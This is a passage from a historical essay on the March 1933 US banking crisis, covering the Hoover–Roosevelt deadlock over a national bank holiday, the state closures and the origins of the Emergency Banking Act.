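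Shortly before dinner Mills had asked the attorney general, William Mitchell, whether the president could declare a bank holiday. After a long discussion with Wyatt and a Treasury lawyer, Mitchell authorised them to report that section 5 of the wartime act gave "sufficient color of authority" if Hoover thought the emergency justified using it. An official acting under color of authority has a respectable argument that the law allows his action, though a court may later disagree.

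During the meeting, Mills told the Board that Attorney General Mitchell considered the matter "not free from doubt". Mitchell did not feel he should advise Hoover to act without the "consent and approval of the incoming administration".

The members nonetheless agreed that a bank holiday was needed on Friday, Saturday and Monday, on the understanding that Congress would meet on Monday and pass a banking law by Tuesday. At 11:10 p.m. Mills telephoned Woodin in front of the group to tell him so. Word later came that there would be no action that night, and the meeting broke up.

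Awalt, the acting Comptroller, joined the meeting late and recalled less agreement than the minutes record. Two Board members, Adolph Miller and Charles Hamlin, thought Hoover could use the act to stop withdrawals for hoarding, and the trouble would then clear up without a bank holiday. They may have given way before Mills made his call.

Awalt also describes the bargaining, which the minutes leave out. Mills said that Hoover was prepared to declare a three-day holiday, but only if the new administration promised to call Congress for Monday. To close the banks without that assurance "might be fatal". Mills put this to Woodin by telephone, Woodin put it to Roosevelt at the Mayflower Hotel in Washington, and the answer came back to Mills, who consulted Hoover. Awalt places Woodin in New York, which would have made the exchange even slower. (He may have misremembered, since Time reported that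 Woodin travelled to Washington with Roosevelt that afternoon.)

Roosevelt proposed instead that Hoover declare a holiday until noon on Saturday, when his term ended, and that Roosevelt take responsibility from then on. Mills was unwilling. At 2 a.m. he tried to telephone Hoover and learned that the president had gone to bed.

The two offers were closer than the outcome suggests. Both would have closed the banks on Friday and Saturday, and Roosevelt's would have given him the rest of the weekend to decide about Monday. They differed mainly over the special session of Congress, but only slightly, since Roosevelt had largely accepted the need for an early session in his letter of 1 March. He had hoped to settle the date by Thursday but did not name one.

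Roosevelt had some reason to be wary of the Board's timetable, which gave Congress until Tuesday to pass a law that officials had only partly drafted. They finished it on Thursday 9 March, after four days of almost continuous work. But he could have promised a session in the coming week without promising a law by Tuesday. His usual objection, that he would share responsibility without having authority, was weak here because he would already be president when he called Congress.

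### Friday afternoon at the White House

On Friday morning Mills was more hopeful. According to Myers and Newton, he told Hoover that banks in the larger cities had taken their own precautions and that a general closing before the inauguration might be unnecessary. By the afternoon this hope had gone. Awalt put the New York Fed's losses that day at more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency, which left it about $250 million short of its required reserves.

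Roosevelt came to the White House at 4 p.m. for the courtesy call that a president-elect customarily made on the day before the inauguration. In Time's account, the subject of the banks simply came up. In Raymond Moley's version, the chief usher whispered to Roosevelt that Hoover had planned a conference on the banks with Mills and Meyer. Roosevelt sent for Moley at once, and Hoover was surprised when Moley arrived. Moley wrote in his 1939 memoir that he never understood why Hoover had arranged the conference this way.

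According to Time, Roosevelt was willing for Hoover to proclaim a national bank holiday, but Hoover would not do it. Hoover was willing to ask Congress for a government guarantee of half of all bank deposits, an idea Roosevelt did not accept. They parted after an hour and a half without agreeing on anything.

Time did not name its source, and Roosevelt's side had an interest in the story. But Hoover later confirmed the part that made him look worse. He wrote in his memoirs that he refused to declare a holiday because banks with most of the country's deposits were still meeting withdrawals. He said that until the last moment he wanted Roosevelt to approve an order that would limit withdrawals but leave the banks open.

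This is hard to reconcile with Awalt's report that on Thursday night Hoover was ready to close the banks for three days. Awalt heard it from Mills rather than from Hoover, and Mills, who favoured a holiday himself, may have gone further than Hoover would have. But Mills had spoken to Hoover earlier that evening, and the condition Awalt remembered, a session of Congress on Monday, also appears in the minutes. Hoover probably was willing to close the banks on Thursday if Roosevelt met his terms, and later forgot this or left it out of his memoirs.

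Hoover's memoirs are wrong, or at best misleading, about the Board. He wrote that on 2 March the majority "again declined" to recommend anything to Roosevelt or Congress, and he called the Board a "weak reed". The minutes show that the Board recommended more than he had asked for, and that Mills passed the recommendation to Roosevelt's choice for Treasury secretary the same night.

### What did Roosevelt say on the telephone?

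Hoover and Roosevelt spoke again on Friday night, and the accounts of what they said conflict.

Hoover gave the earliest account in a letter to Meyer on 4 March, which survives in the papers of the Federal Reserve Board. He wrote that Roosevelt had told him at 11 o'clock the night before that he "did not wish such a proclamation issued". In his memoirs, Hoover wrote instead that he had called to offer the order on withdrawals and foreign exchange, and that Roosevelt, with Senator Carter Glass beside him, had declined to approve it.

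According to Glass's authorised biography, which Todd quotes, Roosevelt explained to Glass at 11:30 p.m. that he had told Hoover the state governors could take care of closing banks. After an earlier request, Roosevelt said, he had sent Woodin to tell Mills that he would not approve a proclamation. In the account given by the Hoover library's audio guide, *The Banking Crisis*, Hoover telephoned twice and Roosevelt answered that the governors were free to do as they wished.

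In another account, more favourable to Roosevelt, Hoover asked for nothing. He rang at about ten to say he had decided not to act, and again at one in the morning to say that officials were still at work and he just wanted to keep Roosevelt informed.

Most of the evidence suggests that Roosevelt withheld his approval of a proclamation but did not object to Hoover issuing one. An objection would have come close to vetoing a national bank holiday while he was still a private citizen, whereas withholding approval left Hoover free to sign. Time reported that Roosevelt was willing for Hoover to act, Awalt understood him to think that Hoover had ample authority, and in the Glass biography Roosevelt speaks of withholding his approval. Hoover could easily have reported "I will not approve it, and the governors can deal with it" as "he did not wish it issued", particularly in a letter written to rebuke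 Meyer.

Roosevelt may also have become more resistant since Thursday, because he had less to gain from a national order. By 11 p.m. on Friday, an order from Hoover would have covered only Saturday morning's banking, and the governors of New York and Illinois were already talking to their bankers about closing.

Roosevelt still expected to need one himself. When Glass asked what he intended to do about the banks, he answered, "Planning to close them, of course." He would use the Trading with the Enemy Act. Glass protested that the act had probably lapsed with the peace treaty, but Roosevelt said the advice he had received was "precisely the opposite". Hoover cited this conversation in his memoirs, arguing that if Roosevelt believed the law was valid, he had all the more reason to join in using it at once. The complaint is fair, though Roosevelt could have replied that a valid law would have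 let Hoover act without him.

The Board made one more attempt, writing to Hoover to stress how badly the country needed him to act. By his account, the letter arrived at 1:30 a.m. He replied that the Board had already known that Roosevelt was opposed, that the attorney general had repeated his advice, and that the two governors were ready to close their banks. He was "at a loss to understand" why it had written in the last hours of his administration. The Board may have wanted its advice on the record, as Hoover had with his own letters in February. It also had a practical reason to seek a federal order. Selgin points out that no governor could legally close a Federal Reserve Bank, so only a federal order could reliably stop foreign central banks from converting dollars into gold.

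Hoover's secretary, Theodore Joslin, found him angry and depressed on 3 March. Joslin's diary, quoted by the National Archives, ends with Hoover's remark, "We are at the end of our string."

### Would Hoover's alternatives have worked?

The order Hoover preferred, which Mills drafted in February, would have kept banks open but let them pay out cash only for necessities. It would also have restricted purchases of foreign currency so that people could not move their money abroad. Hoover believed it would have relieved the banks, allowed ordinary business to continue and given the public time to calm down.

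A serious weakness of Hoover's proposal to limit withdrawals was that it relied on the same section of the same wartime act as a bank holiday. If a court ruled that the president had no power to close a bank, he might have no power to limit its withdrawals either. Hoover was therefore asking Roosevelt to endorse a milder measure that was no safer legally. The order would also have required thousands of banks to judge which payments were necessary, and would have left insolvent banks open alongside sound ones.

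Economically, though, the order was a reasonable idea, and Roosevelt's holiday soon came to resemble it. Within about a day, according to Time, the Treasury was letting closed banks pay out currency (though not gold) for payrolls, medicine and necessities, and by Tuesday many were doing business on that basis. Hoover later called closing the banks "the American equivalent of the burning of the Reichstag", the fire that Hitler used as a pretext for emergency rule. The comparison looks absurd given how similar the two plans were. Roosevelt's did have one large advantage, because it made every bank stop normal business and so let officials decide which were sound enough to resume it.

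The deposit guarantee had less support. The Board would not recommend it, and Hoover himself acknowledged its "inherent dangers" in his letter of 2 March. Sources disagree about how much it would have covered. Hoover described a guarantee up to the value of each bank's assets, Todd gives 80 per cent, and Time reported 50 per cent.

A partial guarantee does not stop a run unless the government also freezes the rest of the deposit. Suppose a woman has $1,000 in a bank and the government guarantees half of it. She gets $1,000 if she withdraws today but can count on only $500 if she waits and the bank fails, so she does better to withdraw. Hoover understood this, and the version of the guarantee he described in his memoirs would have frozen the unguaranteed part of each account until the bank had reorganised. That might well have stopped withdrawals from weak banks, but it would have done little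 to stop people converting dollars into gold, because a depositor who feared a devaluation could still withdraw her guaranteed $500 and exchange it for gold.

Congress also had to pass the guarantee, and by Friday afternoon it had less than a day left. Hoover offered to send an emergency message, but he was convinced the Democrats would pass nothing unless Roosevelt told them to. Glass and Senator Robinson had told him so at the White House.

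During the panic of 1907, banks in many cities used jointly issued certificates to settle payments among themselves and save their cash. Awalt doubted that this would work again in 1933, because the banks in 1907 had mainly been short of money, whereas many now had bad assets. A certificate backed by the whole group would therefore make sound banks answerable for unsound ones. During the Detroit crisis in February he had suggested giving each bank certificates for only part of its assets, perhaps 80 per cent for one and 60 per cent for another. Nobody could arrange this in time, and many towns had no clearing house to issue the certificates.

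On Friday, officials also prepared a joint resolution to deal with the banks. This was the best answer to the legal doubt, since Congress could have given Hoover the power that Mitchell was unsure he had. But the Senate adjourned that night without passing it. Roosevelt could have asked the Democratic leaders to support it, and Hoover could have sent it to Congress publicly and dared them to vote it down, but neither seems to have tried.

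### Why did waiting suit both men better than acting?

Hoover was willing to act if Roosevelt approved, but Roosevelt, though content for Hoover to act, would not give his approval. Each could therefore blame the other, with some justification, for the failure to act.

The table shows how two people can get stuck in this position even if both want the banks closed. The figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Hoover's figure for signing includes the chance that a court overturns his order, and Roosevelt's figure for approving represents the loss of some freedom after 4 March. The table has no row in which Roosevelt approves and Hoover does not sign, because Hoover had said he would sign if Roosevelt approved.

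| Hoover | Roosevelt | What happens | Cost to Hoover | Cost to Roosevelt | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Approves | The banks close on Friday and the new Congress soon confirms the order. | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Signs | Withholds approval | The banks close on Friday, but the order may not survive in court. | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Does not sign | Withholds approval | There is no national order until Roosevelt is president. | 20 | 10 | 100 |

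If Hoover expects Roosevelt to withhold his approval, he expects to lose 30 by signing alone and 20 by waiting, so he waits. Roosevelt knows that Hoover will not sign without him. He loses 25 by approving and 10 by keeping quiet, so he keeps quiet. They end up in the bottom row, where the total loss is 130. It would have been 30 if they had cooperated and 40 if Hoover had signed alone.

Neither Hoover nor Roosevelt would bear much of the harm that a banking collapse would do to depositors, employers and everyone else who needed a working bank. Hoover had already lost the election and, on 2 March, had two days left in office. Roosevelt could expect the public to blame Hoover if the banks failed before the inauguration.

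Small changes would have broken the deadlock. If Mitchell had advised Hoover to go ahead without conditions, the downside for Hoover of signing alone might have fallen from 30 to 15, and he would have signed. If Hoover had asked Roosevelt only for the date of the special session, not for approval of the order, the downside for Roosevelt might have fallen below 10.

The table omits Hoover and Roosevelt's disagreement about the remedy. Hoover thought a bank holiday might do more harm than good while most deposits were still in banks that could pay. If he was sincere, part of his reluctance to sign had nothing to do with Roosevelt or the courts, and better bargaining would not have removed it.

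### Could Hoover have acted alone?

The legal case for acting began with section 5(b) of the statute. Roosevelt's proclamation of 6 March quotes its opening: "the President may investigate, regulate, or prohibit" (*Proclamations, 1933*, 1933). Those words do not limit the power to wartime, and Congress had never repealed them. The attorney general thought they were strong enough to defend.

The legal case against a presidential closure was also substantial. Hoover's legal advisers told him that Congress had probably left the section in force by oversight, and that another law appeared to have ended all the war powers when peace came. In Awalt's account, Mitchell called the authority "a mere shoe string". Glass doubted that any president could close state-chartered banks, or force solvent ones to shut. Todd notes that Wyatt had argued in December that the federal government could regulate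 state-chartered banks. But Wyatt was writing about laws that Congress might pass, so his argument does not settle what a president could order without such a law.

Hoover feared that an order to close the banks on such weak legal grounds would produce "a mass of legal conflicts" and that banks would refuse to obey. Some banks might then have stayed open while others closed, and depositors could have sued the closed banks for refusing to pay. Selgin concludes that Hoover's concerns had some basis, though he thinks it far from clear what would have followed if a court had ruled against Hoover.

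The weak point in Mitchell's advice was that it required Roosevelt's consent. Roosevelt held no office, so his consent could not make an unlawful order lawful. It would have been useful as a sign that the new Congress would almost certainly ratify what Hoover had done. Hoover therefore needed to judge how likely Congress was to ratify the order if Roosevelt said nothing.

Roosevelt would very likely have let an order by Hoover to close the banks stand, and Hoover's side had good reason to know this by Thursday night. When Roosevelt proposed a holiday until Saturday noon and offered to take responsibility afterwards, he was telling Mills that he did not consider the closure illegal or plan to reverse it. Disowning Hoover's order would have meant reopening the banks during a panic or arguing against a power he meant to use himself.

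Later events support this. Roosevelt's attorney general, Homer Cummings, approved the proclamation of 6 March after minor changes to an existing draft. Roosevelt relied on the same doubtful section for almost four days, until the Emergency Banking Act, passed on 9 March, confirmed his actions. The act also amended the section to cover any national emergency declared by the president, so the lawyers who wrote it evidently thought the old wording needed strengthening. But they fixed it within a week, and could have confirmed an order by Hoover in the same way.

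Closing the banks was a greater political risk for Hoover than a legal one. If he had closed every bank in the country two days before leaving office, he would have admitted that his efforts to save them had failed, and Roosevelt could have reopened them and taken the credit. There is also a reasonable argument that a president whom the voters have rejected should not take such a drastic step on doubtful authority, since his successor has to live with the results, though this argument is weaker when the successor has invited him to act.

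Rauchway writes in *Winter War*, as quoted by Selgin, that Hoover wanted to keep the banks open until the weak ones had failed in the panic. This does not fit Hoover's conduct well, since he had tried to arrange loans for the failing Detroit banks and was still proposing a deposit guarantee on his last afternoon in office. Selgin attributes the delay to Hoover's doubt that he could lawfully close the banks, which is closer to the truth, but Hoover also doubted that he needed to. He explained in his memoirs that most deposits were in banks that were still paying depositors.

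The best time for Hoover to act alone was Thursday night. The Board was unanimous, the banks would not open for several hours, and Roosevelt had offered to take over on Saturday. Awalt recalled that some of Hoover's advisers wanted him to take the chance. Given what Hoover knew then, they were probably right. Roosevelt could have removed most of the risk for Hoover by announcing a date for the special session, which he called three days later anyway.

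## What did officials below the two presidents manage to do?

When Hoover's term ended without a proclamation closing the banks, most of them were already shut or restricted. On Friday night, officials at the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the state capitals had closed the most important banks still open, after spending much of the day trying to avoid responsibility for doing so. Over the next five days, some of the same people worked with Roosevelt's Treasury secretary on the law that let the banks reopen. They had drafted two of its main parts while Hoover was president.

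### Why wouldn't Chicago lend to New York?

The New York Fed was running out of gold on Friday 3 March, and the obvious remedy was help from a Reserve Bank that still had plenty. The Board had looked at Chicago's reserves for this purpose two days earlier, according to the *Index* (1933) to its minutes. New York now asked Chicago to buy $100 million of its government securities, or to lend against them, but Chicago refused.

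The large commercial banks in Chicago had a lot to do with this. Awalt explains that they expected any gold sent to New York to leave the country. They ordered about $100 million of gold so that the Chicago Reserve Bank could not send it east. Walter Wyatt, the Board's general counsel, recalled in an oral history quoted by Wigmore that some of them threatened to withdraw all their deposits from the Reserve Bank the next morning. If the Reserve Bank helped New York, it might also lose gold in a run by the Chicago banks.

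Reserve Banks normally helped each other. *Mutual Assistance between Federal Reserve Banks* (Eichengreen, Mehl and colleagues, 2015) found that the Reserve Banks shared gold in emergencies between 1913 and 1960, and that a bank that received gold in one crisis could provide it in another. Such sharing works if the lender expects to get its gold back. In March 1933 Chicago had reason to doubt that it would, because the gold might end up in Paris, and after a devaluation New York would repay in dollars worth less gold.

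The Board could have forced the other Reserve Banks to lend. On Friday it suspended their reserve requirements instead, which let New York legally keep paying out gold after falling below the 40 per cent minimum but did not add any gold. On Saturday the Board again declined to compel lending, perhaps because the Reserve Banks had closed by then and the matter could wait. On Tuesday 7 March it made the Reserve Banks of Boston, Cleveland, Richmond, Chicago and St Louis provide $245 million.

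The same transfer on Friday might have made a difference. On Sunday Senator Carter Glass asked George Harrison why the New York Fed had not gone on using its reserves, since that was what they were for. Harrison replied that if it had opened on Saturday and Monday, it might have lost them all. His answer was reasonable for New York alone. It had $381 million left and had lost more than $200 million in gold on Friday, so two more days like that would have emptied it. With another $245 million it would have had $626 million, enough to last about three such days, past the inauguration and probably through Monday.

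This may be too hopeful, since withdrawals were speeding up. But Awalt's figure for Friday's losses includes wire transfers, and gold wired to another Reserve Bank stayed in the system. The twelve Reserve Banks together held roughly $3 billion.

New York's commercial banks cooperated no better. Before the Guaranty Trust stopped buying dollars in Paris, it proposed that ten banks share a $150 million commitment to keep the market going, and asked the New York Fed to help organise them. Wigmore found in Harrison's papers that the New York Fed did not help and that no other bank would take part.

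### Who would ask for a holiday in New York?

In his essay for the Cato Institute, Selgin follows Fuller in stressing that New York Fed officials, rather than ordinary bankers, first urged Hoover to declare a national bank holiday and, when that failed, turned to Governor Herbert Lehman, who could close New York's banks. The New York Fed's directors also resolved to suspend gold payments if they could get neither a holiday nor a new law.

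Governor Herbert Lehman of New York at first refused to declare a bank holiday because no responsible authority in the state had asked him to. For some hours it was hard to find one willing to ask. If commercial banks made the request, their depositors might think the banks couldn't pay them. A request from the central bank might lead foreigners to doubt that it could pay them in gold.

George Davison, who chaired the association of New York clearing house banks, told the New York Fed's directors that most of the city's banks were in fine condition and that it was "wholly wrong to pin the request for a holiday on them". He then tried to get the state's superintendent of banks, Joseph Broderick, to ask for a holiday on his own initiative and so "save the prestige" of the clearing house banks and the New York Fed. Broderick refused to do so without a joint request from both. This exchange comes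 from a memo that Broderick himself wrote in December 1935, which portrays him rather favorably.

Harrison was also under pressure from Washington. According to Wyatt, Eugene Meyer did not want newspapers to report that the Federal Reserve had asked governors to close the banks, and he urged the Reserve Banks not to ask. Yet Meyer spent part of that night telephoning governors himself. He may have been willing to persuade them privately as long as there was no formal request for newspapers to report, or he may have changed his mind once it was clear that Hoover would not sign.

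Harrison eventually joined the clearing house banks in asking Lehman for a bank holiday. He was as reluctant to take the blame as Hoover or Roosevelt, but he had much more to lose by waiting, because if nobody asked, his bank would open on Saturday morning and people would withdraw its gold.

### How did the governors come to close the banks?

Late on Friday the Board still thought it unlikely that the governors of New York and Illinois would act. Mills then told the members there was no chance that Hoover would issue a proclamation. The only option left was to persuade the governors of the states with Reserve Banks to act in the few hours before business began.

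Illinois was the difficult case after New York. As Awalt remembered it, the governor would not declare a holiday unless Lehman did so first. This was sensible, since closing alone would have meant admitting to a crisis in Chicago that New York had not admitted to. Once Lehman agreed, the governor of Illinois had little reason to hold out, because if New York closed alone, everyone who needed cash or gold would try Chicago next. According to the *Index*, Mills reported in the early hours of Saturday that both men would probably sign, and both did.

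Meyer and his staff tried to persuade the other governors. Clyde Herring of Iowa agreed at once. Meyer also telephoned George White of Ohio, who had opposed a moratorium nine days earlier. Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania was in Washington, but he answered neither the telephone nor the door. Meyer told Awalt years later that they sent a fire engine to the house to wake Pinchot, who consented at about 5 a.m. Massachusetts and New Jersey also declared holidays.

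The Board then told the other Reserve Banks that New York and Chicago were closing and advised them to consider their own position, and none of the twelve opened.

Officials had therefore achieved by telephone most of what a proclamation would have done for Saturday, but the closures were not uniform. New Jersey had been relying on a law that restricted withdrawals, and declared a holiday that night. Each state's closure ran for its own period under its own rules. The outcome also depended on a sequence of decisions that could have failed at several points. If Harrison had gone on obeying Meyer, Lehman might have had no request to act on, and Illinois would have been waiting for New York.

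### What did the Treasury do on inauguration day?

After breakfast on Saturday, with a few hours of Hoover's term left, Mills called a meeting in his office about how to reopen the banks. Nobody had yet ordered a national closure, but Mills assumed Roosevelt would have to. He met with Awalt, Treasury Under-Secretary Arthur Ballantine, Treasury Assistant Secretary James Douglas, Emanuel Goldenweiser of the Board's staff, and Parker Gilbert of the Wall Street bank J. P. Morgan.

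The officials sorted the banks into three classes. Class A banks were liquid enough to meet every demand and could open immediately. Class B banks needed help first, and class C banks would open only after a reorganisation, if at all. Awalt's office supervised 5,938 national banks and had examined most of them twice a year, so he was able to estimate that about 2,200 belonged in class A. He later thought this was some 400 too low. The officials knew much less about state banks, especially those outside the Federal Reserve System.

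Mills spent the afternoon dictating a plan to Awalt and Goldenweiser, although Hoover was no longer president. He sent it to William Woodin's hotel with a note that he would be at home all evening if Woodin wanted to call. He called it a "tentative outline" open to many variations. It began with a national proclamation under which every bank would be closed on the same terms. The class A banks would then reopen with enough currency to pay anyone who asked. Mills expected the public to calm down once it saw that these banks could pay. Class B banks would follow, some of them after writing down what they owed depositors and raising new capital, from the government if necessary.

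Roosevelt and Woodin called a much larger meeting for Sunday, with Federal Reserve officials, members of Congress and bankers from Boston, Philadelphia, Richmond, New York and Chicago. The participants discussed many things but agreed only to recommend a bank holiday. Shortly after noon on Monday, Mills asked Awalt whether the continuing conference was making progress. Awalt said no, so Mills took a few people to his office to produce something definite. They finished at 2:30 on Tuesday morning. Adolf Berle, one of Roosevelt's advisers, sat in on the drafting.

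The new administration adopted this plan with one important change, to open more banks. On Thursday 9 March Awalt, the only witness before the Senate banking committee, testified that he could open about 2,600 national banks without the Emergency Banking Act and about 5,300 with it.

Ballantine and Douglas, who had both served under Hoover, largely ran the bank holiday. By Tuesday the Treasury had issued more than a dozen regulations, which let banks make change, open safe-deposit boxes and handle the payments needed to ship food.

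### Which emergency measures began under Hoover?

| Measure | What it did | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation of 6 March | Suspended banking across the country. | Hoover's lawyers and Wyatt had prepared a draft on 2 and 3 March. |
| Act, Title I | Confirmed Roosevelt's orders and strengthened his powers over banks and gold. | On 3 March officials had drafted a joint resolution to confirm an order by Hoover. |
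| Title II | Let the Comptroller appoint conservators to run troubled national banks, and made it easier to reorganise them. | Awalt and Wyatt had written it before the crisis. |
| Title III | Let national banks issue preferred shares, which the RFC could buy. | Wyatt had drafted most of it in early 1933. |
| Title IV | Widened Reserve Bank lending and provided for a new emergency currency. | Mills's group worked out the currency plan on 6 and 7 March. |

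Title II dealt with a problem that Awalt's office had often faced. The insolvent bank in the earlier example had $85 to meet $100 of claims. Its depositors might all do better by accepting 85 cents on the dollar and letting it reopen than by waiting for its loans to be sold in a slump. But the Comptroller needed every creditor and shareholder to agree, so a small minority could block the plan. Awalt thought the answer was to borrow from bankruptcy law, where a majority can bind the rest. He and Wyatt wrote a bill, which he locked in his office because he saw no chance of getting it through Congress. He says the whole bill went into the Act.

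Title III was meant to raise the missing $15. Hardly anyone wanted to buy new shares in a national bank in 1933, because if the bank failed, a shareholder could lose his investment and also have to pay in again, up to the face value of his shares. Someone who bought $100 of new shares could therefore lose $200. In March 1932 Franklin Fort, a Newark banker and former Republican congressman, had suggested to Hoover that banks should issue preferred shares or debentures that did not carry this liability.

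Hoover seemed to favour Fort's proposal, but nothing happened for a year. John Pole, then Comptroller, feared that another law to help banks so soon after the RFC's creation would alarm the public. When Fort tried again in January 1933, the RFC's directors were lukewarm. Mills supported a draft, and Melvin Traylor, who needed capital for his own bank in Chicago, took the idea to Glass. Glass asked Awalt for the text that same afternoon but never introduced it. Roosevelt caused none of this delay. Even if the draft had passed, it would not have let the RFC buy the shares, which was the feature that would matter most if private investors stayed away.

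The currency provision removed the limit that the 40 per cent rule had placed on lending. A Reserve Bank could back the new Federal Reserve Bank notes with banks' other assets instead of gold, so it could meet a run without using up its free gold. Silber, in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that Roosevelt used these provisions to push the Federal Reserve into effectively insuring deposits in the reopened banks. If he is right, this was the most important part of the Act, and also the part that officials had prepared least.

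The idea of supplying currency through the Federal Reserve has a disputed origin. Raymond Moley wrote that Woodin hit on it while playing his guitar. Awalt replies in a footnote that Woodin got it from the plan Mills sent him on 4 March. But in Awalt's main account, Mills was still suggesting on 6 March that banks use scrip, a temporary substitute for money, and Goldenweiser said they should use the Federal Reserve. The 4 March plan includes a promise of adequate currency but leaves the method unsettled. Mills probably deserves credit for the aim and Goldenweiser for the method, though Woodin may have reached the same idea by himself.

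The proclamation had the longest history. Awalt says that in 1918 Milton Elliott, then the Board's lawyer, whose staff included Wyatt, arranged for wording in the Trading with the Enemy Act that the government could one day use to stop gold exports. In June 1932 a member of the Board asked Wyatt for a memorandum on whether the government could restrict gold or hoarding. Meyer told Wyatt to answer only orally, because Hoover was "so jittery" that he might use the power if he saw it on paper.

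Awalt heard this from others and wrote it down in 1958, so the wording may have been polished in the retelling. If it is broadly true, Meyer helped create the difficulty he faced on 2 March. A written opinion in June would have given the attorney general nine months to settle his doubts. Instead, he took up the question shortly before dinner on the night an answer was needed. Wyatt did tell Mills that autumn that the act would be sufficient.

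Mills, Hoover's Treasury secretary, had asked because he was considering how the country might leave the gold standard. Wigmore, citing a 1958 newspaper article, goes further and says Mills and Ballantine had worked out a plan to devalue. In February Hoover was asking Roosevelt to rule out a policy that Mills had been studying.

### Can Awalt's account be trusted?

Awalt was a career official with no campaign to defend, but he had reasons to tell the story this way. He admired Mills, disliked Meyer's circle and claimed Title II as his own idea. He also misremembered some details. He dates the Monday after the inauguration to 5 March, but it was the 6th. Before the *Business History Review* published the memoir in 1969, its editors sent the pages on Detroit to Henry Ford II, who replied that Awalt appeared to have the size of the Ford deposits wrong. Awalt had also described Edsel Ford as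 chairman of a banking group when he was only a director.

Awalt's main claims are better supported. *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta 2021) cites Mills's letter to Woodin of 4 March, notes that Goldenweiser made on 3 March, and a personal account that Awalt wrote that month. All three are in Awalt's papers, so they are less independent than they look, but other people wrote two of them and none depends on what he remembered in 1958. The minutes of the Federal Reserve Board record that Hoover's attorney general and Wyatt were in Mills's office on the evening of 2 March, drafting a proclamation. This supports Awalt's account over the story that Roosevelt's attorney general, Homer Cummings, discovered the legal authority after taking office.

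The account of the drafts in the safe depends heavily on Awalt's word, but the drafts would help explain how the work was done so quickly. Officials settled the plan early on Tuesday and Congress passed the bill on Thursday. It would have been hard to invent a system for reorganising and recapitalising banks in between.

Conti-Brown and Vanatta agree that supervisors such as Awalt have had too little credit, but they also correct the impression, which the memoir can leave, that Hoover's men solved the crisis and Roosevelt only signed the result. Under Hoover, they argue, supervisors could identify troubled banks but had no power to close them. Roosevelt gave them that power during the holiday, and their decisions to keep some banks shut made it believable when he said that the others were sound. On this view, neither Roosevelt nor the supervisors could have succeeded alone. The history of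 Titles II and III fits this view, since both were sensible but had stayed in a safe.

### Why could the officials work together?

The officials were arguing about facts they could check, whereas Hoover and Roosevelt would never agree on whether fear of the New Deal had caused the panic. To find out how many national banks could pay their depositors, Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief examiners early on Wednesday, and he had their lists by the next morning. His staff stuck coloured pins in a borrowed map to see which parts of the country would have no bank, and Roosevelt thought the map was great.

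Many of these officials also kept their jobs, or at least continued to work, after Roosevelt took office. Wyatt, who had worked on the wartime act in 1918, was still the Board's lawyer when Roosevelt relied on that act. Awalt, Ballantine and Douglas continued working under Woodin. The people who had written the drafts were still there, so nobody had to explain them to a new team.

Privacy also helped. When Hoover sought Roosevelt's cooperation in December, he asked for a public act, and the letters were in the newspapers within days. Mills sent his outline privately to a hotel, so Woodin could use as much of it as he liked without endorsing Hoover or telling anyone where it came from. Awalt thought Woodin would not have told even Moley at the time. Because the arrangement was private, Mills got little of the credit.

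The most productive work came after Roosevelt took office at noon on Saturday, when he had the power to act and no longer needed to share responsibility with Hoover. Woodin had met Mills, Meyer, Harrison and Davison in New York earlier that week. They had much of the same information then, but Woodin had instructions not to agree to anything. Even earlier, after the election, Awalt had asked Senator Pat Harrison of Mississippi to warn Roosevelt about the banks and urge him to appoint a strong Treasury secretary. The senator did so, but Awalt "got no comfort from his report". Good relations between officials let them prepare a decision before the inauguration, but they could not make it themselves.

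The goodwill did not extend to everyone, either. By Monday it was clear that Roosevelt's people did not want Gilbert, a Morgan partner, around, and he gradually dropped out of the work. Mills stayed a little longer and was anxious to help, but when the banks were reopening he told Awalt that he knew he was not wanted.

### Who would vouch for the reopened banks?

Officials again became reluctant to take responsibility as soon as they had to choose which banks to open. Woodin and Awalt wanted each Reserve Bank to recommend the member banks in its district. A Reserve Bank that had approved a bank could hardly refuse to lend to it if depositors came back for their money. Meyer and his advisers thought the Treasury should decide and take the consequences. The argument grew so bitter that Meyer's staff had a stenographer record everything Woodin said, and Woodin refused to go back to the Board.

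The Reserve Banks had some reason to worry. Wigmore quotes New York Fed officers who said that nobody could appraise the banks accurately in the time available. On 11 March, Roosevelt read Awalt the radio address planned for the next evening, and Awalt began to say that in the hurry a few unsound banks might be reopened. Roosevelt cut him off and said that they were going to open only sound banks.

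Harrison and Meyer spent Friday 3 March looking for someone else to take responsibility for closing the banks. For the reopening, the New York Fed asked Roosevelt to protect it against losses. It was satisfied on 11 March, when it learned that he was writing a letter accepting, as far as he could, the moral obligation to keep the reopened banks open. The Treasury got its way over the recommendations.

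John Calkins, governor of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, refused to recommend reopening the Bank of America, which owed depositors more than $600 million. An examiner had warned in July 1932 that the bank would be in jeopardy if conditions and management stayed the same. But a newer report did not show it to be insolvent, and Awalt feared for banking everywhere west of Chicago if it stayed shut. Roosevelt left the decision to Awalt and Woodin, who telephoned Calkins at about six in the evening, Washington time, and argued with him until he gave in at two in the morning. California's two senators waited in the outer office for part of the evening.

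## What did the delay cost, and what did Roosevelt's refusal preserve?

In February Hoover asked Roosevelt for a pledge on gold, the budget and borrowing, and on 2 and 3 March he asked him to approve an emergency order on the banks. The pledge would have ruled out the policy that several economists credit with much of the recovery in the spring of 1933. Approving the order would have required very little of Roosevelt, since he closed the banks himself three days later. But the country probably lost less in those three days than accounts of Hoover's last nights in office suggest.

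### How much of the damage came from the delay?

The harm done by the failure to coordinate is only the difference between what happened and what would have happened if Hoover and Roosevelt had agreed. It doesn't include all the losses of the banking crisis, because banks that had lent too much against farms and houses were going to lose money whoever was president.

The Federal Reserve Board's weekly figures for currency in circulation, which Silber reproduces, date the panic quite precisely.

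| Week to | Currency in circulation ($ billion) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 1933 | 5.38 | |
| 8 February | 5.47 | |
| 15 February | 5.56 | Michigan closes its banks on the 14th. |
| 22 February | 5.70 | |
| 1 March | 6.43 | |
| 8 March | 7.25 | The national bank holiday starts on the 6th. |
| 15 March | 6.98 | Banks start to reopen on the 13th. |
| 29 March | 6.07 | |
| 26 April | 5.71 | Roosevelt takes the country off gold on the 19th. |
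| 26 July | 5.31 | |

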